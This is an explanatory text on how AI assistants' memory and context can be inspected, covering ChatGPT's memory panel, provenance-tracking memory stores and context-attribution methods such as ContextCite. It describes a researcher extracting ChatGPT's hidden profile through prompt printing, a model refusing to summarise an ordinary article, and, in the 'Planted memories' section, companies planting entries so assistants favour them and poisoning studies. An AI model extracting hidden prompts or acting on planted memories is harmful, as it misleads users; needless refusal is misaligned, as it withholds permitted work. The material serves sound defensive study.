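OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself, and they could read and delete the saved notes in the settings. From September 2024, ChatGPT showed a "Memory updated" notice in the conversation when it changed these notes. Checking what ChatGPT had stored was then about as easy as reading a memory block in Letta.

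However, the list was missing a lot. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that ChatGPT saved notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Notes also went out of date, so in August ChatGPT might still have treated the trip as upcoming. In April 2025 OpenAI added a second kind of memory based on chat history. A background process called dreaming condensed past conversations into information for future ones. Users could switch this off or ask ChatGPT what it remembered, but they couldn't see these memories in a list.

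### The profile in the prompt

To find out what the second memory contained, the security researcher Johann Rehberger asked ChatGPT in spring 2025 to print the relevant parts of its system prompt. He published the results in *How ChatGPT Remembers You* on his blog, Embrace The Red. The saved notes appeared with their dates, followed by five more sections that users could not inspect or edit.

| Section | What Rehberger found |
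|---|---|
| Response preferences | 15 entries on how he seemed to like his answers, such as in structured formats |
| Past topics | 8 detailed entries, some about conversations from 2023 |
| User insights | 14 entries, including his name, city, profession and conference talks |
| Recent conversations | About 40 chats, with the time, a short title and everything he had typed, but none of ChatGPT's replies |
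| Usage data | Usually 17 entries in the web app, including the account's age, average message length, screen size and use of dark mode |

When Rehberger asked ChatGPT about three specific topics from about a year earlier, it found none of them. ChatGPT seems to have received a ready-made profile with each conversation, rather than searching his old conversations as he had expected. Two people could therefore get different answers to the same question because of profiles that neither could read. Rehberger suggested that this might explain some of the odd ChatGPT behaviour that people post online and others fail to reproduce.

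Rehberger's evidence is weaker than a saved copy of the prompt, because he had to rely on the model to print it accurately. He noticed that the model sometimes moved entries from other sections into the list of saved notes, and one printout included three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. He checked his findings on two accounts, so the overall structure is more credible than the exact wording of any entry.

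### What the panel lists

By January 2026, ChatGPT could search old conversations. TechRadar's *After today's big memory upgrade, ChatGPT can now remember conversations* (2026) reported that Plus and Pro subscribers could ask about a chat from a year earlier and click Sources for a link to it. On 5 May, OpenAI introduced memory sources for personalised answers on all consumer plans, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

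Clicking the Sources icon below an answer opens a list of saved memories, past chats and custom instructions, which are standing directions from the user. Plus and Pro subscribers may also see files from their ChatGPT library and emails from a connected Gmail account. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users may be able to open a source, correct or delete a saved memory, delete a chat, or mark a source as relevant or not relevant. If the traveller in the Lisbon example used ChatGPT, the panel might list the March limit of €120 under a hotel recommendation, and the traveller could correct the limit there. A colleague who opened a shared link to the conversation would see the recommendation without its sources.

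A month later OpenAI released a new version of dreaming and a page called the memory summary. The new version revises memories as time passes, so a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one. The summary describes ChatGPT's memories of the user's work, interests and plans. Users can type a correction or highlight a passage and change it.

The panel lists individual items behind one answer, while the summary gives an overview of what ChatGPT may use in any answer. OpenAI says the summary may omit minor details, material that doesn't belong in a summary, and anything drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't show one by one. A fact missing from the summary may therefore still be in ChatGPT's memory.

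Automatic revision might have helped the traveller by replacing the €120 limit in September. But *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* found that repeated rewriting can make an agent's notes worse. Users may have trouble finding out what ChatGPT had stored when it gave an old answer, because OpenAI mentions a version history only for saved memories, and only on some plans.

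### What a listed source could mean

The panel can omit entire conversations that ChatGPT retrieved. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) says it may show some of the most relevant past chats instead of every chat ChatGPT "searched and referenced". OpenAI also warns that sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response", which could include the model's training.

The panel is less useful than Letta's viewer for ruling out a source, because the model may have read a chat that the panel doesn't list.

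It is also unclear whether a listed source affected the response or was only retrieved. In the hotel booking, the harness retrieved three notes, but only the March limit changed the choice. The panel would show all three notes if OpenAI lists everything retrieved, but only the March limit if it lists just what affected the response.

| Possible meaning of a listed source | Entries for the hotel booking | What OpenAI has published |
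|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT retrieved it | The March limit, quiet rooms and breakfast | The example above implies this for past chats |
| The model reported using it | Whatever the model named, perhaps only quiet rooms and breakfast | No statement on whether the model chooses the entries |
| It changed the answer | Only the March limit | Wording that suggests influence, but no description of a test |

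OpenAI's wording suggests that the listed sources influenced the answer. The launch post says users can see "what context was used", and the help page describes sources as information that "contributed to personalization". To establish that a source changed an answer, OpenAI would need an ablation or an attribution method. If the entries come from the model's own report, they could be wrong, as any such report can be. The safest assumption is that ChatGPT retrieved a listed chat and that some part of the system ranked it as relevant. The list can therefore help a user find outdated information, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT gave a particular answer.

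Even a complete list of influences would omit notes that ChatGPT should have retrieved but didn't. The September note about the €180 allowance would not appear, even though ChatGPT's failure to retrieve it caused the bad booking. In *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, chiemi_baba reported that ChatGPT could still find some notes saved in February 2026 but not notes from July 2025. Another user replied that OpenAI's help article didn't seem to explain how ChatGPT calculates relevance. One user's experience doesn't establish a general fault, but the panel wouldn't help that user find the cause.

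A memory can also affect an answer indirectly. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details to write web searches, such as a dietary preference in a search for restaurants. Suppose it searched for "Lisbon hotels under €120". The results would probably leave out the hotel next to the conference centre, so the model couldn't recommend it. The panel might list the March limit, but the user would need to see the search itself to understand how the limit affected the answer.

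VentureBeat warned in May that the panel's incomplete record could conflict with the audit systems companies already have. For example, a company's log might show that ChatGPT retrieved seven chats while the panel lists three, and both could be working as intended. The log is the better source for investigating what text the model received, provided it contains that text.

### One fact in several places

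If the traveller finds the March limit in the panel and deletes the saved memory, the figure may still be in the chat where the traveller first mentioned it, in a budget spreadsheet in the library and in an email from the employer. It may also be in later chats, because ChatGPT adds another copy to the conversation history each time it recommends a hotel under €120 and mentions the limit.

Deleting a fact from one place in ChatGPT doesn't delete it everywhere. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting either one leaves the other in place. Disconnecting Gmail prevents further access to the emails but doesn't delete chats that already used them. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact to delete it from the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, library files and connected apps. The changes may not take effect immediately, and OpenAI may keep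 logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

Some of the controls do less than a user might expect. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up the information but leaves the original source in place. "Delete and turn off memory", which OpenAI added on 12 June, deletes the remembered information shown in the summary but not past chats. If the user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats.

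If a fact is merely out of date, correcting it is probably safer than deleting it. A traveller who changes €120 to €180 gives ChatGPT a newer figure to use, whereas only deleting the saved note may leave the old figure uncorrected in several chats.

### Sources in Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, keeps its memory in a form closer to ChatGPT's original list. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026) describes short files arranged by topic, which Claude updates during conversations. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the settings list everything Claude remembers, and users can read, edit or delete each topic. OpenAI doesn't claim that its memory summary is complete.

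On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats. A tool call in the conversation shows that a search took place, and citations link to the original chats. Anthropic describes these citations only for searched chats, so a user who suspects that a memory topic influenced an answer may have to read through the topics and guess.

Claude users have the same problem with duplicates, because deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memory entries Claude made from it. Anthropic also says its audit logs for companies don't record individual members' edits to their memories. An investigator couldn't use those logs to find out whether an employee had changed a topic after Claude gave a bad answer.

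Google's Gemini can draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube history and past searches through a feature called Personal Intelligence. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that a user's emails and photos often exceed the model's one-million-token window by orders of magnitude, so the software has to select and condense them. The paper describes mistakes that can follow. Gemini might find a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets and conclude that the user likes the music, when the tickets were a present for a brother. It may also overlook a correction and suggest a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak. A link to the receipt would make the first mistake easy to spot. The second would be harder to diagnose, because the user would need to know whether Gemini had failed to retrieve the correction or had read it and ignored it.

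Google makes more modest claims than OpenAI about what its links mean. *View related sources from Gemini Apps* says the links may include content "related to parts of Gemini's response", which doesn't imply that Gemini used it. A "Previous chats" label indicates that Gemini referred to earlier conversations, but *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label can appear by mistake. Google says Gemini in Docs and Drive may miss a source it used, cite a document it didn't directly use or make up a source. A log of retrieved documents couldn't contain an invented one, so the model presumably writes at least some of those citations itself.

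Google tells users who want to remove a fact from Gemini to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app it came from. If they do only one of these, Gemini may still find the fact in the remaining chats or the connected app.

The same help page describes a "Try without personalization" button, which regenerates an answer without personal context. ChatGPT's users can make a similar comparison by asking a question in two temporary chats, one with personalisation and one without, and Claude's users can turn memory off before starting a chat. These are crude ablations that require no access to the software, and they remove many pieces of information at once. A model's answers also vary between runs, so the traveller would have to repeat the comparison several times. If the distant hotel came up only with personalisation turned on, something in the stored information was probably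 responsible. To find out whether it was the March limit, the traveller would have to change that one note, check that no other copy of the limit remained, and ask again.

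## Memory stores that record where each entry came from

Suppose a user finds the note "Hotel Miradouro has step-free access" in an agent's memory. A traveller may have mentioned it after staying there, or the agent may have guessed it from a photograph or copied it from the hotel's website. The agent may also have checked with the hotel in spring and received a correct answer, before builders removed the lift. A plain-text store holds the same sentence in all four cases, so a user reading it in a context viewer can't tell them apart. In 2026, several research groups built stores that also record an entry's source, the facts it is based on, or the value it replaced.

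### Typed entries in MEMIR

*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when an agent confuses entries of different kinds. In one example, someone asks how many screenplays Joanna has written. Her conversations mention a first screenplay, a later project and a recent work, and an agent that reads these as separate notes may count the same screenplay more than once.

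The MEMIR system divides a conversation into pages, which are groups of turns, and spans, which are verbatim passages. A language model then extracts cues, such as names and dates, and writes claims, which are short factual statements. MEMIR treats only claims as facts, and each claim must link to at least one span. If a search finds a span or a cue, MEMIR uses it only through a linked claim and discards it if there is none. The answering model receives each claim with its source passages and dates.

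In one test conversation, a plan moved from 3 p.m. to 4 p.m., and the search returned both the old and new times. MEMIR used the claim from page 23 as direct evidence for 4 p.m. and kept the claim from page 13 as history. A developer could trace either claim back to the original words. But the rule only requires a link to exist. The model that writes the claims may overstate a passage, and the passage itself may be wrong.

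On BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about 20 very long conversations, MEMIR averaged 48.3 points and the next best system averaged 40.7. For questions about contradictions, the scores were 32.3 and 20.6. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten conversations, MEMIR led on most measures. But with the smaller of two models, it scored 70.2 on questions that combine several facts, while another system scored 74.8.

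Jin and colleagues also removed four parts of the system one at a time: the claims, the cues, the rule that search results must pass through claims, and the grouping of each claim with its evidence. They conclude that these parts work together to make answers more reliable. But each removal also changed what the system searched or how it arranged the text, and they never removed only the links to sources, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from recording origins.

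### Dependency-tethered memory

A note with a good source can still go out of date. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that publish software, models and datasets. The agent is supposed to confirm that each item passes verification before publishing it. Checks can be slow or expensive, so the agent saves the results.

In one simulated history, the agent checks three items in the first session, and all of them pass: a library called grouse v2, a model it uses called aspen v3, and a key called onyx v4 that the model's signature depends on. In session 23 the user mentions that the key is no longer valid, and in session 29 the user asks the agent to publish the library. The store still contains the library's passing result, which was correct at the time, so an agent with ordinary memory publishes the library without a new check. A search based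 on the request finds nothing about the key, because the user mentioned only the library in the request and only the key in the earlier warning.

The paper defines passing as follows, where *u₁* to *uₙ* are the versions that version *v* directly rests on:

passₜ(v) = ownₜ(v) ∧ passₜ(u₁) ∧ … ∧ passₜ(uₙ)

A version passes at time *t* if nothing is wrong with the version itself and everything it depends on also passes. One failure can therefore invalidate saved results several dependencies away.

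A better model can't solve this by reading its notes more carefully. Suppose two stores differ only in that one records the key's failure, and a search returns the same notes from both. The agent then has no basis for publishing in one case and refusing in the other. It would have to run a new check, which the memory was supposed to make unnecessary.

The researchers' system, Tether, adds a field called `derived_from` to each saved verdict, listing the exact versions the verdict rests on. In simplified form, the store looks like this after session 23:

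```
grouse v2   verified: true    derived_from: aspen v3
aspen v3    verified: true    derived_from: onyx v4
onyx v4     verified: false   derived_from: (none)
```

After each session, a language model reads the transcript and about ten related records, then updates the store. The model fills in `derived_from` when it saves a verdict, because the item's dependencies have usually just come up in the conversation. When the user later asks to publish the library, ordinary code follows the links through the whole store, reaches the failed key, and gives the agent the library's record with `verified: null` instead of `true`. Without a passing verdict, the agent runs a new check.

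A newer version of anything in the chain has the same effect, even if the old version is still fine. Because of this caution, Tether withdrew 9.6% of the passing records that were still correct. A successful new check doesn't clear the trigger, so the agent may have to repeat the check at every later request.

Tether changes only the copy it gives the agent. The store still has the original verdict and the chain to the failed key, so an investigator could work out why the agent checked again. But the store contains `true` where the context window contained `null`, so the investigator also needs a saved copy of the model call to see what the agent read.

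A similar field might have helped the traveller with the Lisbon booking. If the March limit of €120 had been linked to the employer's travel allowance, and the September note had recorded a new version of that allowance, the software could have marked the limit as unsettled and the agent could have asked about it. This would have worked only if the model that wrote the notes had recognised the connection both times.

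### Tether's safety and cost

To test Tether, Wang and colleagues generated 60 simulated worlds set in software, research and manufacturing. Code determined which items passed at each point, so scoring didn't rely on a model's judgement. A language model that wasn't given the hypothesis played the user by turning scripts into chat messages. An agent without memory then worked through each history once, and every memory system received the same conversations. Each failure came at least five sessions after the verdicts it undermined.

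The agent then handled 720 requests, each to publish three to five items. It was instructed to rely on memory when memory settled the question and to check otherwise. The table covers items that failed because of something they depended on. Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti are existing memory systems.

| Memory | Failing items published | Checks per request |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (check everything) | 0% | 4.05 |
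| Tether | 0.3% | 2.54 |
| Tether without links | 61.9% | 1.08 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 2.01 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 3.45 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 3.35 |

Tether needed 37% fewer checks than checking everything, and the agent published 4 of the 1,364 failing items, compared with 844 without the links. The two versions used the same search method and agent instructions, and their note-writing prompts differed by one paragraph, so this comparison isolates the effect of recorded dependencies much better than MEMIR's does.

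More context helped less than the links did. Without links, the agent still published 25% of these failing items, even when both it and the note-writing model received the entire store. A simpler rule, withdrawing every saved verdict whenever anything fails, was as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks.

The agent also published 11 items that had themselves failed. Each time, the user had mentioned the failure while asking for something else, and the model updating the store had not changed the old verdict.

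The results depend heavily on what that model records. In the main test, users stated each dependency in the same message that asked for the check, and the model recorded 99.8% of the links. In a second test, users stated the dependencies in separate sessions. When they did so before the check, the model recorded 84% of the links and the agent published 9.4% of the items with a failure further up the chain. When they did so afterwards, the figures were 66% and 22.1%. Across this second test, the agent published 1 of the 370 such items whose chain was recorded in full and 40 of the 81 with a missing link. An investigator can't easily spot the gaps, because an empty `derived_from` field may mean the verdict rests on nothing else or the model missed the connection.

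A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, published 30% of these items with Tether. Of the items that had themselves failed, it published more with Tether (24%) than without the links (9%). The researchers also replayed 24 real security advisories for libraries in the Go programming language. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a new check, Tether prevented every publication further down the chain, while the version without links allowed 62%. When the user only mentioned the advisory in passing, both versions published about two thirds of the directly affected items. Wang and colleagues recommend that agents check everything if links may be missing and even one failing publication would be unacceptable.

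The idea dates back to truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which recorded the reasons for each belief and withdrew the belief when a reason failed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply it with finer distinctions. If a hotel sells out, their system marks the old record of its availability as superseded, a claim based on that record as needing verification, and an earlier decision as history. When the researchers stopped these changes from spreading along the links between entries, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also supplied the links themselves, so the test did not cover identifying them, the step on which Tether most depends.

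### The ledger in Memory of Memory

*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) focuses on what happens to a value after a new one replaces it. Suppose a client's budget rises from $30,000 to $50,000, and a week later the user says the increase was a mistake. If the store overwrote the first figure, it can't restore it. Even if it kept both as separate notes, it may not show which figure the $50,000 replaced.

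When a user increases a figure from $30,000, the memory system P-Mem keeps both values and records that the second superseded the first. If the user retracts the increase, P-Mem follows that link and makes $30,000 current again. For each new fact, a language model chooses whether to accept a new value, reject the old one as wrong, record a conflict, resolve a conflict or revoke the current value. An investigator can use the resulting ledger to distinguish a value that was once correct from one that was always a mistake.

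In 140 test cases, P-Mem restored the earlier value after every retraction, while a version that deleted replaced values never did. This result nearly follows from the design, since the earlier value appeared nowhere else, so the comparisons with other systems are more informative. Graphiti also kept the earlier value every time but never restored it, because it had no operation for reopening a replaced fact. An agent that just searched old messages recovered the value in 92% of cases, even with 32 unrelated events between the mistake and the retraction.

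The ledger helped more when a fact changed repeatedly. After an object had moved eight times, P-Mem always gave its current location, while an agent searching old messages did so 25% of the time. That agent usually had the relevant messages but couldn't work out their order. When it was given only those messages, in order, it answered correctly 94% of the time, so most of the benefit came from knowing the sequence of events.

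Results on ordinary conversations were weaker. Qin and Lu asked 78 questions about facts that had changed. Removing superseded messages from the search results reduced outdated answers from 23.6% to 10.9%, but overall accuracy fell from 69.2% to 65.4%. MemoryOS, an existing memory system, gave outdated answers 19.4% of the time. Qin and Lu credit their provenance graph for the reduction, but their appendix describes a different mechanism for this test. A model compared the messages when the question arrived, and the software dropped the older of any two that conflicted. When P-Mem answered from its stored current values instead, 33.3% of its answers were outdated. The small model that wrote the entries had often missed changes that users mentioned in passing, much as Tether's did.

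### Planted memories

Outside text can also leave an entry in memory that affects an agent weeks later, after the original page has disappeared. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 attempts by 31 companies to make AI assistants remember them favourably, for example as a trusted source. The attempts' success varied between assistants and over time. A user might not notice a successful attempt, because the recommendation would look like any other.

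*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested whether recording where entries came from protects against planted ones. Six models each worked as an office assistant through 60 simulated sessions, with 150 planted items per model. When the store didn't record origins, the share of planted items that led to a wrong action ranged from 2% for the most cautious model to 93% for the least cautious. When the models could see a label for each entry's source, the share was 1% or less for four of them, but still 15% and 67% for the other two.

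Motwani then had the software enforce the labels by asking the user before it acted on information from outside. No planted item succeeded unless the simulated user approved it, but the software interrupted the user more often. Even when nobody had planted anything, each model got only 86% of requests right without asking the user, down from between 89% and 100%. The planted texts were simple and not designed to get around the defence, so determined attackers would probably do better.

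When a memory store records origins, an investigator who finds one suspicious entry can list everything else from the same source. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that one entry may leave traces in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes and shared stores, so deleting the original isn't enough. Links from each copy to its source would help find these traces. Motwani found that removing everything from a malicious source worked only if the agent's own notes had kept the link to that source.

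Careless removal can destroy useful memories. In *MemSecBench* (2026), attempts to repair a store removed the planted content in 86.3% of cases but preserved the harmless entries in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports that, in the project's own benchmark, a recorded source was the most useful aid for recovering a compromised store. Its proposed format also keeps an audit trail when it deletes an entry, unless the user asks for permanent deletion.

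Origin labels can be wrong. The links that Microsoft found filled in the user's message box automatically, so a store that treats everything in that box as the user's own words would label a planted note as trustworthy. For the experiment, Motwani assumed that attackers couldn't reach the user's messages. A separate weakness of P-Mem is that it doesn't check how reliable a source is before replacing an old value with a new one. The ledger would still contain the old value, but someone would have to notice the problem and restore it.

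### Origin and influence

A complete history of a note doesn't show whether the note affected an action. In *MemSecBench*, agents recalled planted content in 76.1% of cases on average, but it affected their decisions in only 53.7%. An investigator who blamed every planted entry an agent recalled would sometimes be wrong.

For the Lisbon booking, an investigator could use recorded origins to trace all three retrieved notes to the traveller's own words and see that the March limit was out of date. But the records would look the same if the agent had ignored the notes and picked the distant hotel because it came first in the search results, so the investigator would still need an ablation to find out whether the notes affected the choice.

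## ContextCite: measuring which passages shaped an answer

Removing passages from a long context one at a time by hand, to see which affected an answer, would be slow. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) automated the test and named the task context attribution, which means scoring each part of the context by how much it led the model to produce a particular statement.

The scores measure how much a sentence influenced the answer, so one that the model misinterpreted should get a high score even though it doesn't support the resulting statement.

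### Removing one note at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out removal. The software keeps the model's original output, removes one source from the context and calculates how probable the same output would have been without it. A source can be a document, a sentence or even a word. The model doesn't write a new answer, so random variation between answers doesn't affect the result. The score of source sᵢ is

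τᵢ = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without sᵢ, Q)

where R is the original output, C is the context and Q is the query, which stays in place.

For the Lisbon booking, R is the request to book the distant hotel, and the sources are the three retrieved notes. The table extends the earlier invented log-probabilities to all three notes.

| Note removed | Log-probability of the booking request | Score |
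|---|---:|---:|
| None | −0.22 | |
| March limit | −2.30 | 2.08 |
| Quiet rooms | −0.23 | 0.01 |
| Breakfast | −0.21 | −0.01 |

ContextCite attributes the answer almost entirely to the March limit. Suppose the harness had retrieved a note from April, "Keep hotels under €120", instead of the one about breakfast.

| Notes removed | Log-probability of the booking request | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | −0.22 | |
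| March limit | −0.23 | 0.01 |
| April limit | −0.23 | 0.01 |
| Quiet rooms | −0.25 | 0.03 |
| Both limits | −2.30 | 2.08 |

Each limit now scores close to zero because removing one leaves the other in place. The note on quiet rooms ranks first, but its lead is too small to mean anything. Only removing both limits together shows their effect.

### How ContextCite calculates its scores

ContextCite removes random sets of sources instead of single ones. It splits the context into *d* sources, usually sentences, and draws a list *v* of ones and zeros that keeps or removes each source with equal probability. It then calculates the probability of the original output with the remaining text:

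f(v) = p(R | the sources that v keeps, Q)

A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes it awkward to predict by adding up scores. ContextCite therefore converts it to a logit, which has no such limits:

g(v) = log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) )

After repeating this for a number of random lists, it looks for weights that predict the logits from the sources each list kept:

g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

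The weights are the attribution scores. ContextCite fits them with LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

This is also why the method needs few trials. If *k* of the *d* sources matter, theory suggests that the number of trials has to grow only in proportion to *k* log *d*. In one example with a context of 98 sentences about Antarctica, 32 trials with random removals were enough to show that two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. The 32 extra model calls can run in parallel, and the same calls can be reused for every statement in the answer.

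Duplicates get more credit from ContextCite than from leave-one-out removal, but still too little. If the context has only one note about the limit, including it raises the probability of the booking from 0.1 to 0.8 and the logit from about −2.2 to 1.4. The note's weight is therefore about 3.6, ignoring the small effect of the penalty. If the April copy is also in the context, removing the March note affects the probability only in the half of the trials that also lack the April note, so each note gets a weight of about 1.8. With five copies, removing one affects the probability in only a sixteenth of the trials, so each gets about 0.2. A traveller whose old limit appears in several chats, a spreadsheet and an email could have this problem.

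With two copies, the fitted formula also wrongly predicts that removing one would lower the probability of the booking from 0.91 to 0.62, when it actually stays at 0.8. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected duplicates to cause trouble, and they suggest setting aside a few removals to check the predictions before trusting the scores. They also note that removing a sentence can change the meaning of its neighbours. If "He sometimes visits San Francisco" follows a sentence about Charlie, deleting the sentence about Charlie may make "he" refer to someone else.

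Duplicates are common in real documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long reports, slides and papers, where a sentence often repeats a figure from a chart. In the main sample from one benchmark, 19.5% of questions had another copy of a required fact outside the passage the benchmark marked as the source. The researchers then tested four models on questions with copies that the models had answered correctly. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct when only the marked passage was hidden but failed when every known copy was hidden. These figures rest on only 25 to 32 questions per model. Software that automatically looked for copies and hid them together recovered 78% of this difference for three of the models. Even so, hiding copies can only show that the answer depended on the fact. If two passages contain it,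 no combination of removals can show which one the model used.

### Testing the scores

Attribution scores have no answer key, so researchers check them against further removals. One standard test, the top-*k* log-probability drop, removes the *k* highest-scoring sources together and measures how much less likely the original output becomes:

drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k sources, Q)

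A larger drop means the method found more influential sources. In the first Lisbon example, a method that ranks the March limit first gets a top-1 drop of 2.08, and one that ranks quiet rooms first gets 0.01.

The other, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), covers all the scores rather than just the highest. The tester removes several random sets of sources and, for each removal, adds up the scores of the remaining sources and measures the actual probability of the output. The LDS is the rank correlation between these totals and the probabilities. It is 1 if the totals put the removals in the right order and around 0 if they are no better than random.

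In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries, with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out removal, average attention weights, text similarity and gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. A smaller test with Llama 3 70B gave similar results. Llama 3 8B was also better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it saw only the highest-scoring sources, and it answered questions more accurately when the researchers asked again with only those sources in the context.

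The researchers also tested whether ContextCite could find malicious instructions hidden in documents. For one type of attack on Llama 3 8B, the hidden text got the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks. On Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% of handwritten attacks and 85% of automatically generated ones, with only about twenty examples of each. The paper's main text puts the rate above 95% for both kinds, which its detailed results don't support. At least one of the misses may have been correct attribution. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, even without the hidden text, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire.

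### AttriBoT's shortcuts

Leave-one-out removal needs one model call for each source, plus one for the full context. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, reduced the cost with four shortcuts:

- The software saves the model's computations for the text before the removed source and reuses them. This should halve the work, and in practice made it about 1.6 times as fast.
- It removes whole paragraphs first, then tests individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. A paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
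- A smaller model from the same family calculates the scores. Those from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers, and a 1-billion-parameter model still reached 0.88.
- The small model draws up a shortlist and the large model scores only that. With ten sources on the list, the 8-billion-parameter model kept 85% of those with unusually high scores from the large one.

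Combinations of these shortcuts ran more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out removal, and calculating the scores took about a thirtieth as long as writing the answer. Their scores still matched the exact ones better than those from the other methods the researchers tried.

The shortcuts have the same problem with duplicates, and grouping can make it better or worse. If both copies of the limit are in one paragraph, removing that paragraph reveals their effect. If they are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs may look unimportant, in which case the software never tests the sentences in them.

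AttriBoT's smaller model only has to calculate the probability of an answer that the larger model wrote. Developers who use commercial models, which often don't reveal the necessary log-probabilities, might therefore use an open model as a substitute. Liu and colleagues tested only substitutes from the same family as the larger model, so their results may not apply to substitutes from other families.

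A later comparison in Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, gave mixed results. These are the figures for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document:

| Model | Top-1 drop, ContextCite | Top-1 drop, AttriBoT | LDS, ContextCite | LDS, AttriBoT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.66 | 23.29 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
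| Qwen3 8B | 45.20 | 92.24 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 32B | 26.51 | 27.02 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The LDS favours ContextCite because it measures the effects of random removals, which ContextCite fits its weights to. The top-1 test favours exact leave-one-out removal, which always scores highest because it computes the same quantity that the test measures. AttriBoT's low drop with Llama 3 8B therefore suggests that its approximation, or the way the researchers ran it, often missed the most influential source.

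None of AttriBoT's shortcuts guarantees a maximum error. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does, provided the model is stable, meaning that the effects of interactions between tokens shrink rapidly as the interactions get more complicated. The method estimates what would happen if the model partly ignored many tokens at once, and uses the results to work out the effect of removing each token. For a permitted error ε, the number of model evaluations grows roughly as 1/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the context. Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with stability in Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, so the guarantee is still far from covering the models that run most agents.

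### Does attention explain an output?

Attention weights seem to offer an alternative that needs no extra computation, since the model already computes them. Each of a model's many attention heads sets its own weights on the earlier tokens. A common shortcut is to average the weights across all heads and treat the passages with the most attention as the most influential.

Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights show which inputs shaped a model's output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) recounts that Jain and Wallace found the weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance and could often be changed substantially with little effect on the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter responded with *Attention is not not explanation*. Serrano and Smith found that a weight helped predict the effect of setting it to zero, but that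 gradients predicted it better. The ContextCite experiments added to the doubts, because average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

One reason is that averaging treats all heads alike. In an example from the 2025 paper, a model read a report of an American football game and listed the distances of a kicker's three field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head put most of its weight on those numbers in the report, while two others put most of theirs on apparently unrelated words.

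The paper's method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head. The score of source sᵢ is

scoreᵢ = Σ θₗₕ · Attnₗₕ(sᵢ)

where the sum runs over every head *h* in every layer *l*, Attnₗₕ(sᵢ) is the attention that head pays to the source while the model writes the output, and θₗₕ is the head's learned coefficient. To learn the coefficients, the software removes random sets of tokens and adjusts θ until the scores predict the effects. Training took 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or 64,000 model passes. After that, scoring a new answer took less than half the time of one pass. ContextCite needs 32 passes per answer, so the training pays for itself after about 2,000 answers.

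AT2 predicted the effects of removing passages about as well as ContextCite did with many trials, even on a model where average attention did poorly. It also worked when the researchers trained it on general instructions and tested it on other tasks. Attention therefore contains useful information about which passages influenced an answer, but using it requires identifying the heads that provide it, which a raw attention map does not do.

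This doesn't settle the whole dispute, because AT2 defines influence as the effect of removal, and someone could want more from an explanation. Its formula also ignores interactions between sources, so duplicates remain a problem. Attention also affects the probability of every option, not just the one the model outputs. If the travel agent's model gave the distant hotel a probability of 0.8 and the nearer one 0.2, some of its attention might have gone to text that supported the nearer hotel.

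### When the model already knows the answer

A passage can also get a low score because the model learned the same fact in training. Suppose a programmer asks whether a function works in an old version of a software library, and the context includes the documentation page that confirms it. If the model had already learned this, removing the page would barely change the answer, so the page would look irrelevant.

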